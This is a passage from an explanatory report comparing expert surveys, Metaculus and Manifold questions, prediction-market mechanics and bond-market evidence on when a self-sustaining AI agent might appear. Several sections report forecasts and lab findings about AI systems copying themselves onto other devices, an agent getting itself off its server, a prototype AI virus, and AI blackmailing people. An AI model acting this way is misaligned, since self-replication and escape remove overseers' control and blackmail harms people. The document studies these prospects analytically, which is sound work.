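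Neither target is close to what a self-sustaining agent needs. A more relevant milestone in the AI Impacts survey was building a payment-processing website from scratch, which respondents gave at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028. An agent might use that skill to open an online shop, but it would still need to attract customers.

### What a conditional forecast can tell us

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold, first unconditionally and then assuming AI had achieved certain test results.

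In one survey, AI progress was measured by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, counts as a fourfold increase. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

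The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they assumed that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

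To see what such answers imply, let A be the acceleration and E the test result. Then

P(A) = P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × (1 − P(E))

where P(A | E) is the chance of A if E happens. Treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's views, with P(A) at 8% and P(A | E) at 18%. If this person gives E a 30% chance, then P(A | not E) has to be about 4%. The result of the test would therefore matter a lot, moving the forecast up to 18% or down to 4%. For the experts, the same calculation gives 20.5% or 19.8%, so they would learn almost nothing.

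These conditional forecasts do not give a date. For example, forecasters might see a 60% chance of a self-sustaining agent by the end of 2029 if some agent runs a simulated freelance business at a profit by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance if none does. Someone who thinks an agent has an even chance of passing that test should then put the overall chance at 40%, and someone who thinks a pass is 90% likely should put it at 56%. They disagree about the date even though they agree about what the test result would mean. But they can use the conditional forecasts to plan how to change their minds. If an agent passes the test, both should move to about 60%.

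They should move further if the agent passes early. Under a condition such as "by the end of 2027", a pass next month counts the same as a pass on the last day, though the earlier pass would be evidence of faster progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises a known flaw in conditional forecasts: they don't show what causes what, which people often want to know. Agents that pass a test may be more likely to support themselves later only because both result from better models. If so, training an agent to pass the test wouldn't bring the date closer. This matters to someone deciding which research to allow, but less to someone estimating the date, because a test that helps predict the date is useful even if it doesn't affect it.

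METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, one person can shift the median considerably, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of thousands or more.

### Researchers and trained forecasters

A common objection to all these surveys is that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. Building models gives them little practice in making numerical forecasts and later checking how accurate they were. They may also overrate their own field. But someone who knows the technology can recognise a real change in it that a generalist relying on past rates of progress might miss.

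Experts and superforecasters answer identical questions in LEAP, so their forecasts can be compared directly. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that superforecasters expected slightly less progress where they differed. In later waves, superforecasters sometimes expected more progress than experts did.

| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
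| Three $10 billion companies with five or fewer employees | 2032 | 2033 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The superforecasters have also changed their views more than the experts have. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

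The two groups' shared errors look more serious than their differences. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Mythos Preview nearly reached both before the survey closed. On a hard programming test, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed. But the test is small. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them.

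Superforecasters underestimated AI even at forecasting. In early 2026, their median date for AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark was 2028, though Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the published summary lost the nuance in their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate in an older tournament.

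The METR pilot seems to be an exception. The experts' median chance of the acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, and the two groups differed far more on its consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance above 18%, while the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%. But all eight experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so the pilot didn't compare researchers with forecasters.

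Both groups may lack the knowledge most useful for forecasting a self-sustaining agent. The people who run fraud checks at marketplaces, payment companies and server hosts know how many automated sellers they catch and how many they suspect they miss, but no survey has polled them as a separate group.

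## What do forecasting communities and betting markets say?

Forecasting platforms let almost anyone ask a question, so they cover events that expert surveys leave out, including AI agents that earn money or copy themselves. But hardly anyone answers these questions. A set of play-money bets on economically self-sufficient agents, the closest match to the milestone, had seven traders by June 2026. No real-money market on a self-sustaining agent appears to exist.

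### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus is a website where members enter probabilities or dates without staking money. According to its *FAQ*, the community prediction is the median of members' latest forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. The site leaves out bots by default and hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that early forecasts don't sway later ones.

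The method works well only when many people forecast. In an example from the FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, even though the other two forecasts haven't changed.

Old forecasts can also keep counting for a long time. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if its owner hasn't updated or confirmed it for 10% of the question's lifetime. That is about two weeks for a five-month question. But one of the questions on self-replicating AI runs from September 2024 to December 2065, so a forecast on it could count for about four years without being updated or confirmed.

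### How a market price forms

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi stake real money. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share does the opposite. If one trader offers 8 cents for a Yes share and another offers 92 cents for a No share, the platform can take both payments and hold the dollar for whoever is right. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that demand sets the price, rather than experts or the "house". When news makes more people want Yes shares, the price of those shares rises.

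Manifold uses a play currency called mana and gives new members 1,000. A formula sets the prices, so a trader doesn't have to wait for someone to take the other side. In a simple version, each market has a pool of Yes and No shares, and the formula keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose the pool starts with 100 of each, so the price is 50%, and a trader bets 100 mana on Yes. The bet adds 100 new shares of each kind to the pool, and the trader then takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 200 No shares and 50 Yes shares, for a price of 200/(200 + 50), or 80%. A new member could therefore move the price from 50% to 80% with a tenth of their starting mana.

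### Questions about copying

Since September 2024 Metaculus has had a question titled *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication*. In early 2025 it had two forecasters, whose median was 5 November 2026, with a middle 50% range from December 2025 to October 2027. Later that year it had three, and the median was 13 May 2026. By early December 2026 both dates had passed. Whether the forecasts were wrong depends on what "capable" means, since laboratory tests had already found AI systems that could copy themselves under favourable conditions. Three forecasters are also too few to show what the Metaculus community expects. By comparison, a Metaculus question about when AIs will write programs that can program AIs had 627 forecasters by August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

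Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* has much clearer criteria. It resolves yes only if an AI system copies itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. The system must not rely on continued human control, at least one of the copies must itself have made a copy, and at least 10 of the devices must belong to someone else. Accidents and deliberate releases both count. The market settles the same way as a matching Metaculus question, which had no forecasts in January 2025.

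These rules exclude everything described so far. The copying that Vechen reported for Gemini 4 Neon involved two servers, and laboratory tests run on the testers' own machines. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 467* in August that researchers had built a prototype AI virus that runs on the computing power of the machines it infects, but the prototype would count only if it reached other people's devices.

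A real virus of that kind would count as self-sustaining for as long as it lasted. But the market would also pay out for a virus that security companies wiped out within a day, but not for an agent that paid the rent on a single server for ten years.

The price was 82% in January 2025, when the market had 17 traders. It was still 82% in April, with 18 traders and about 2,400 mana. By May 2026 it had slipped to 78%, according to a list of related markets in Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself a full web application?* That looks like growing doubt, but the price should fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. If traders think the event is equally likely in every month, then

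P_later = 1 − (1 − P_earlier)^(T_later / T_earlier)

where T is the time left before the deadline. In April 2025 the market had 4.7 years to run, and in May 2026 it had 3.6. The formula turns 82% into about 73%, so a price of 78% means that traders had become slightly more confident about the pace, or that few of them had looked at the market recently. At a steady pace, 78% by the end of 2029 means an even chance by about January 2028.

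Traders were much more doubtful about Terminator2, an AI agent that bets on Manifold. In June 2026, a market with 15 traders gave it a 7% chance of getting itself off its cloud server before 2027, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

### Questions about earning

The most popular open question about an agent's income is Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million …”*. The AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, before 2030. In September 2024, the question had 57 forecasters and a community prediction of 13%, according to a copy credited to the question's author, Spirit59. By June 2026, it had 79 forecasters and a prediction of 8%.

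Most of that fall could be because less time is left before the deadline. There were 5.3 years left in 2024 and 3.5 in June 2026, so the same formula turns 13% into about 9%. It is more surprising that the figure didn't rise, given how much agents improved in those two years. Perhaps forecasters think the obstacles lie outside the models. Metaculus lists the legal and regulatory environment among the factors that make success less likely.

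An agent could support itself on far less than the $900,000 profit this question requires. One ten-thousandth of that amount, $90, would pay for a year of computing for the average iLands agent.

Illegal income may be easier to get. The 2024 copy also shows Metaculus members giving a 78% chance that by the end of 2028 someone will report an AI system successfully blackmailing a person for more than $1,000. That sum would keep the average iLands agent running for almost 12 years, but the question's title doesn't require the AI to keep the money or act without a criminal directing it.

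The question whose title best matches the milestone is among the least popular. Accrue's *Markets by Interrobang* lists "Economically-self-sufficient AI agent bets" as open in June 2026, with seven traders and about 580 mana traded. By comparison, Interrobang's market on whether Manifold would correct a typo in its FAQ drew 17 traders and about 8,000 mana. The question on AI agents has no single price, presumably because it contains several separate bets.

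*Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio …?* is a market about a skill that might one day help an agent cover its own costs. For the market to resolve Yes, an agent must earn a return of more than 10% by the end of 2026, making its own decisions and holding positions in at least ten markets, with a public record of the results. In February 2026 the price was 88%, with 13 traders. The market's creator, Terminator2, has bet on Yes and will decide the outcome. A portfolio of mana, which is play money, would qualify, so an agent could meet every condition without earning any real money towards its server costs.

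| Question | Platform | Participants | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI capable of self-replication | Metaculus | 3 | November 2026 (early 2025) | May 2026 (later in 2025) |
| Copies on 50 or more devices before 2030 | Manifold | 18 (April 2025) | 82% (early 2025) | 78% (May 2026) |
| Terminator2 leaves its server before 2027 | Manifold | 15 | None | 7% (June 2026) |
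| $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | Metaculus | 79 | 13% (September 2024) | 8% (June 2026) |
| Economically self-sufficient agent bets | Manifold | 7 | None | No single price (June 2026) |
| Agent runs a profitable portfolio by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 13 | 45% (at opening) | 88% (February 2026) |

### What real-money markets offer instead

Most AI markets that attract real money are about which company has the best model, including nearly all those listed in January 2026 by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. The main exception was a market on when OpenAI would achieve AGI, where traders gave it a 23% chance before 2028 and 40% before 2030. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* tracks a similar Polymarket contract, which had 504 traders and $78,000 in trades by June. The contract pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, so traders have to predict the company's statements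 as well as its technology.

Traders will bet on AI agents if the question is dramatic and settles soon. According to Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, a now-closed market on whether an agent from the social network Moltbook would sue a human by the end of February 2026 drew $663,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that sport makes up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and suggests that the platforms have little reason to offer questions that take years to settle or are hard to judge. A question about the first self-sustaining agent has both problems. If someone opened such a market, it might well stay small. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled since 2021. Their average volume was $108,866, but the median was only $5,817, because a few very large markets raise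 the average.

### Turning a price into a probability

A market-implied probability is the probability at which a bet at the current price would break even on average. For a share that pays $1 if the event happens, it equals the price in dollars. Someone who buys a Yes share at 8 cents gains 92 cents if the event happens and loses 8 cents if it doesn't, so they break even on average when the probability is 8%.

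Private bets bear on the question less directly. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that AI would soon make the American economy grow explosively. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) states that MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population.

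If p is the chance of such growth, MacAskill's side breaks even when

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

which gives p = 60/(60 + 240), or 20%.

MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher than 20% and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so the bet's odds are only a point between their estimates that both accepted. Other people may disagree with both sides. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* shows how far a bet's odds can be from a market's price. The market's creator has a $1,000 bet at even odds with the founder of a company called Archivara, which implies 50%. In March 2026 the market, with 25 traders, stood at 11%.

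### Money tied up for years

A trader who buys a share in a long-running market can't use that money until the market settles or the trader sells the share. Suppose a real-money market on a self-sustaining agent has three and a half years to run and the Yes price is 8 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 2% could buy No at 92 cents and expect to get back 98 cents, a gain of 6.5%. But a savings account that pays 4% a year would earn about 15% over the same period, so the trader doesn't buy No, even though the Yes price seems too high.

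In general, if p is the chance that a share pays out, r the annual interest rate and T the number of years to wait, the share is worth at most

p / (1 + r)^T

to someone who wants to do at least as well as the savings account. For the trader in the example, a No share is worth about 85 cents. The Yes price could therefore rise to nearly 15 cents before this trader would bet against it, even though 2 cents would be accurate. For a likely event the distortion goes the other way. Someone who is 95% sure would pay no more than 83 cents for a Yes share. Long-running markets can therefore make unlikely events look too likely and likely events look too doubtful, unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds.

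The growth bet avoids this problem because nobody deposits anything. Each side promises to pay if it loses, and the amounts rise with inflation. But if MacAskill's side thinks there is a 10% chance that the losers won't pay, it needs a 22% chance of explosive growth to break even.

Money may also be worth less to the winners in a world that has become much richer. If a dollar would be only half as useful to MacAskill's side after explosive growth, the $240,000 is worth $120,000 to them today, and they need a 33% chance of winning to break even. The first self-sustaining agent wouldn't make people much richer, so this shouldn't distort bets on it.

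### Few traders and play money

A small amount of trading can move a thin market a long way. Terminator2's market started at 45% and reached 88% after trades totaling 620 mana, less than Manifold gives each new member.

Markets with few traders can also contradict each other. The Manifold question on web applications is about when an AI will keep one running for a year, fixing at least 20 bugs and adding four features, with at least 100 active users in some four-week period. In May 2026 it had four traders, and its prices implied a median in the mid-2030s. They still gave a 4% chance to 2025, which was already over. A related market, on when an AI would build and operate a platform with more than 1,000 users, showed an earlier date, August 2030, although that task sounds at least as hard. With more traders, someone would probably have noticed the discrepancy and bet on it.

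Play money makes such errors more likely to last. A careless bet on Manifold loses only mana, the site's play money, and some people bet for fun or to support an outcome they like. Traders who want to climb the rankings will also do better putting their mana in markets that settle next week than in one that settles in 2030. Metaculus members don't have to stake anything, but they also can't profit from correcting a neglected question.

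### Doubt about how a question will settle

A price also includes the chance that the platform gets the outcome wrong. If p is the chance that the event happens, s the chance that the market recognises it, and f the chance that the market settles as Yes by mistake, then the fair price is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an agent will support itself before 2030, but only a 50% chance that anyone could prove it if it happened, because a profitable agent might keep quiet to avoid competition. If there is also a 5% chance that the market resolves Yes by mistake when no such agent exists, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 on Yes is 32 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance of a self-sustaining agent would underestimate it by 28 percentage points.

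Terminator2 said its own market wasn't above 95% because of this kind of doubt. The best candidate was a Manifold bot called Dagonet, but its accounts mixed profits with loans and bonuses, and nobody could easily prove that its owner wasn't directing it. Subsidies and hidden human help make it hard to judge whether an agent is self-sustaining.

Metaculus administrators can cancel a question they can't settle fairly, and forecasts on it then don't count. They canceled one about whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose $1 million. A news report could have proved a Yes, but proving a No would have taken an impractical amount of research. A question about whether a self-sustaining agent exists anywhere would have the same flaw. Forecasters who expected either a Yes or a cancellation would have an incentive to forecast high. Requiring a report from credible sources, as the 50-device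 question does, solves this problem, but forecasters are then predicting whether an event will be reported rather than whether it will happen.

Careful wording helps, but it can't cover every case. The closed Manifold market *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* ruled out trading and gambling because, with enough agents, a few would get rich by luck. On Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?*, the market's creator decides what counts. One commenter asked about a virus that copies itself but sends its questions to a model in the cloud, which isn't copied.

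Real-money platforms have the same trouble with events that are much easier to judge than whether an AI agent sustains itself "with no human help". Kalshi's staff decide how its markets settle, while on Polymarket the holders of a cryptocurrency vote. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times on whether one jacket counted. In July 2026 two traders sued Polymarket over a market on whether a company would sell Bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

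### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Bond markets avoid the problems of a market with seven traders, and some economists have tried to infer expectations about AI from them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. It argues that both prospects should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

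A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts numbers on this. With a term added for the risk of extinction, it says

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the annual chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% annual chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

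Actual rates are far below those levels. Halperin told the economist David Beckworth in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but not unusual by historical standards. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

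That conclusion is too strong if investors think transformative AI is possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 20% chance that AI will make savings worthless within 30 years, through either abundance or extinction. They would pay about 20% less for a bond that repays them in 30 years, but that would raise its annual yield by only about 0.8 percentage points. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.4 points. Halperin is also more cautious now, saying that interest rates are evidence against growth of around 30% in the near future but would hardly reveal growth of 5%.

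### Do good AI news and interest rates move together?

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. For some bonds the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The theory predicts the opposite, that interest rates should rise when AI companies release impressive models.

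In the simplest model, this means each release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or think an extreme outcome slightly less likely. Either would be an odd reaction to better AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would raise the government's tax revenue much more than its spending. American debt would then be safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

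The pattern depends on which models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases and confirms that yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Yields rose by about as much around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Together, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how capable it is. The release dates may also have coincided with other news.

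Theory doesn't settle whether AI would raise or lower interest rates either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca argues that people who expect AI to replace most labour will race to buy a share of its future earnings, which pushes rates up. But in another paper's model, rates on safe assets fall almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. That paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), and Blockworks points out that Maresca wrote it too.

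Investment may be a better guide than interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so they must expect large profits from AI.

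None of this evidence is much help in predicting when an agent will first support itself. If all 81,000 agents on iLands covered their costs, they would together spend about $7 million a year in an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, which would give bond investors no reason to react. AI could also transform the economy while companies still paid for every agent, in which case MacAskill's side could win the growth bet before any agent had supported itself.

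## Do markets and experts agree, and who has been more accurate?

Markets usually give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, while experts often name the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of happening. To compare the two, a reader has to convert one form into the other.

### Turning a probability into a date

The simplest conversion assumes that the event is equally likely at every moment of the wait. The chance that it happens within T years is then

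P = 1 − e^(−rT)

where r is the yearly rate, and the median wait is 0.693/r years. In May 2026 traders on Manifold gave a 78% chance that an AI system would copy itself onto 50 or more devices before January 2030, which was 3.65 years away. That implies a rate of 0.415 and a median wait of about 1.7 years.

Some markets fit this assumption well. In January 2026 traders gave OpenAI a 23% chance of achieving AGI before 2028 and a 40% chance before 2030. These prices imply annual rates of 0.131 and 0.128, which both give a median around the middle of 2031.

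The method fails badly for Lee's forecast of a self-sufficient AI population, made in a debate with Cotra. Lee gave at most a 10% chance within 20 years. At a constant rate, 10% would imply a median of about 130 years, but Lee's median was 50. Lee must therefore expect the rate to rise, from about 0.5% a year over the first 20 years to about 2% a year over the next 30. The rate must later fall, because Lee sees a 10% to 20% chance that the event never happens, and a constant rate would eventually make the event certain.

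Cotra expects the yearly chance to rise even more steeply. In Planned Obsolescence she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. She thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, but the same chance every year would add up to only 22% over that time. Similarly, LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that three tiny companies would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027. Their median date was 2032, but a constant rate would put it in 2052.

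These experts expect AI to keep improving, so a low probability for the next year or two is weak evidence about their median. The formula is much safer for interpolating between two dates a forecaster has given than for extrapolating beyond them.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Levermore (2023) cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers. When the question asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, which implies a median of 78 years if the chance is the same every year. Across ten narrower tasks, Levermore found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. Still, a market that forecasts probabilities could imply a later date than a survey that asks for years,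 even if the same people answered both.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts also need to date from about the same time to be comparable, because a few months of AI news can move them by years. Participants in a 2022 tournament all stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, so their forecasts can be compared with Metaculus' recorded figures for that day.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next combined superforecaster and expert groups and had them debate before forecasting again. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and rewarded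 written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

One question was about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar, who reported the results with the institute. On the same day, Metaculus members gave 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The strong version also requires robotic skill, so it is at least as hard as the tournament's "advanced AI". Metaculus members therefore expected AI of the tournament's standard at least 6 years earlier than the experts did and at least 20 years earlier than the superforecasters did.

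The groups weren't independent, however. Some tournament teams cited Metaculus' dates and Cotra's forecasts as reasons for their own, and one argued that it might be wise to defer to people who had thought about the question longer. When experts and forecasting communities agree, one group may have copied the other.

The organisers also asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. If the chance in each year from 2050 to 2100, given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant, the medians are about 2070 for the superforecasters and 2053 for the experts. These dates are roughly seven to ten years later than the medians for the question that used a list of tests instead of one person's judgement.

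Few people answered these questions, and only five domain experts gave a probability for Bostrom's verdict. Five domain experts also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and their median was 25%. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%.

### Which disagreements survive?

Manifold's traders and Cotra roughly agree on how likely AI research is to be automated by the end of 2026, though their milestones are not identical. In March 2026, Manifold showed an 11% chance that AI research would be "mostly autonomous" by June 2027. Three judges will settle that question by examining the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and deciding whether an agent did most of the work after receiving a single high-level goal. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of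 2026 the leading AI company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. The largest apparent disagreement is between Manifold's traders and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gave at least 60% for research without humans in *Automating AI Research* (2026), but his forecast is for the end of 2028, two years later than the papers the market will judge.

For AGI, much more of the gap remains after adjusting for definitions. In December 2025, Manifold quoted Metaculus' date as May 2033. The following spring, the forecasts of LEAP's experts implied an even chance by about 2057, 24 years later. LEAP's question is resolved by a panel and Metaculus' by tests, and a similar difference in definition shifted forecasts by seven to ten years in the 2022 tournament. That leaves about 15 years of real disagreement. This estimate is rough because LEAP's AGI must also outperform strong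 professionals in every non-physical occupation.

Two other groups forecast exactly the same milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, AI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2047. About a year later, half of the 421 respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest expected it by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The time between the surveys might explain part of this 17-year gap. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier, and another shift of that size by the end of 2024 would leave a gap of only four years. The AI Digest respondents were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

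Forecasting communities can disagree with each other just as much. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, proposed in 2023 that a capable AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. In April 2025 the 11 traders in Manifold's market *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* gave this a 15% chance by August 2026. At a constant rate, that implies a chance of more than 40% by the end of 2029. A few months later Metaculus members put the chance by the end of 2029 at 17.8%. The Metaculus forecast was lower in both 2024 and 2026, so even a community of several dozen people moved considerably in both directions.

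| Milestone | Community or market | Experts | How much disagreement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (forecasts from October 2022) | Metaculus: 2040 | XPT experts: 2046; superforecasters: 2060 | At least 6 years with experts, 20 with superforecasters |
| AGI (forecasts from December 2025 and spring 2026) | Metaculus: May 2033 | LEAP: about 2057 | Perhaps 15 of the 24 years |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Digest respondents: 2030 | AI researchers: 2047 | Between 4 and 17 years |
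| AI research mostly automated by the end of 2026 | Manifold: 11% | Cotra: 10% | Almost none |
| Copies on 50 or more devices before 2030 | Manifold: 78% | No matching figure | Unknown |
| $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | Metaculus: 8% | No matching figure | Unknown |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No matching figure | Cotra: over 50% by early 2036; Lee: under 10% by early 2046 | Unknown |
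| Agent that covers its own costs | Manifold: no single price | No matching figure | Unknown |

The gaps in the table are in the rows closest to a self-sustaining agent. Comparing the market's 78% for copying by 2030 with Cotra's 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control in 2026 doesn't fill one, because Cotra's event is far stricter. At a constant rate, the market's 78% implies about a 24% chance between May and the end of 2026. That is nearly 50 times Cotra's figure, but the two forecasts are compatible because they cover such different events.

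### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 tournament questions that had settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
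| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One way to compare the groups is to divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four outcomes and multiply the ratios, which gives about 65. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the outcomes were independent, but they probably weren't, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four.

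The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

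The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the existing trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecast. It was also slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

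The institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, so readers can't identify the most believable long-range forecast just by picking the people who scored best on short-run questions.

The AI risk commentators Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also made forecasts about the olympiad. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win gold by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky came closer, though he still thought failure more likely. Traders in that market at one point raised the chance to 85%, but they could update as AI improved, so it would be unfair to compare their final price with a forecast made years earlier.

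### AI researchers' forecasts

In the 2016 survey that Levermore examined, AI researchers made forecasts about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. Levermore judged that AI could do 10 of them by February 2023, while the researchers' forecasts implied about 9.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(P − outcome)²

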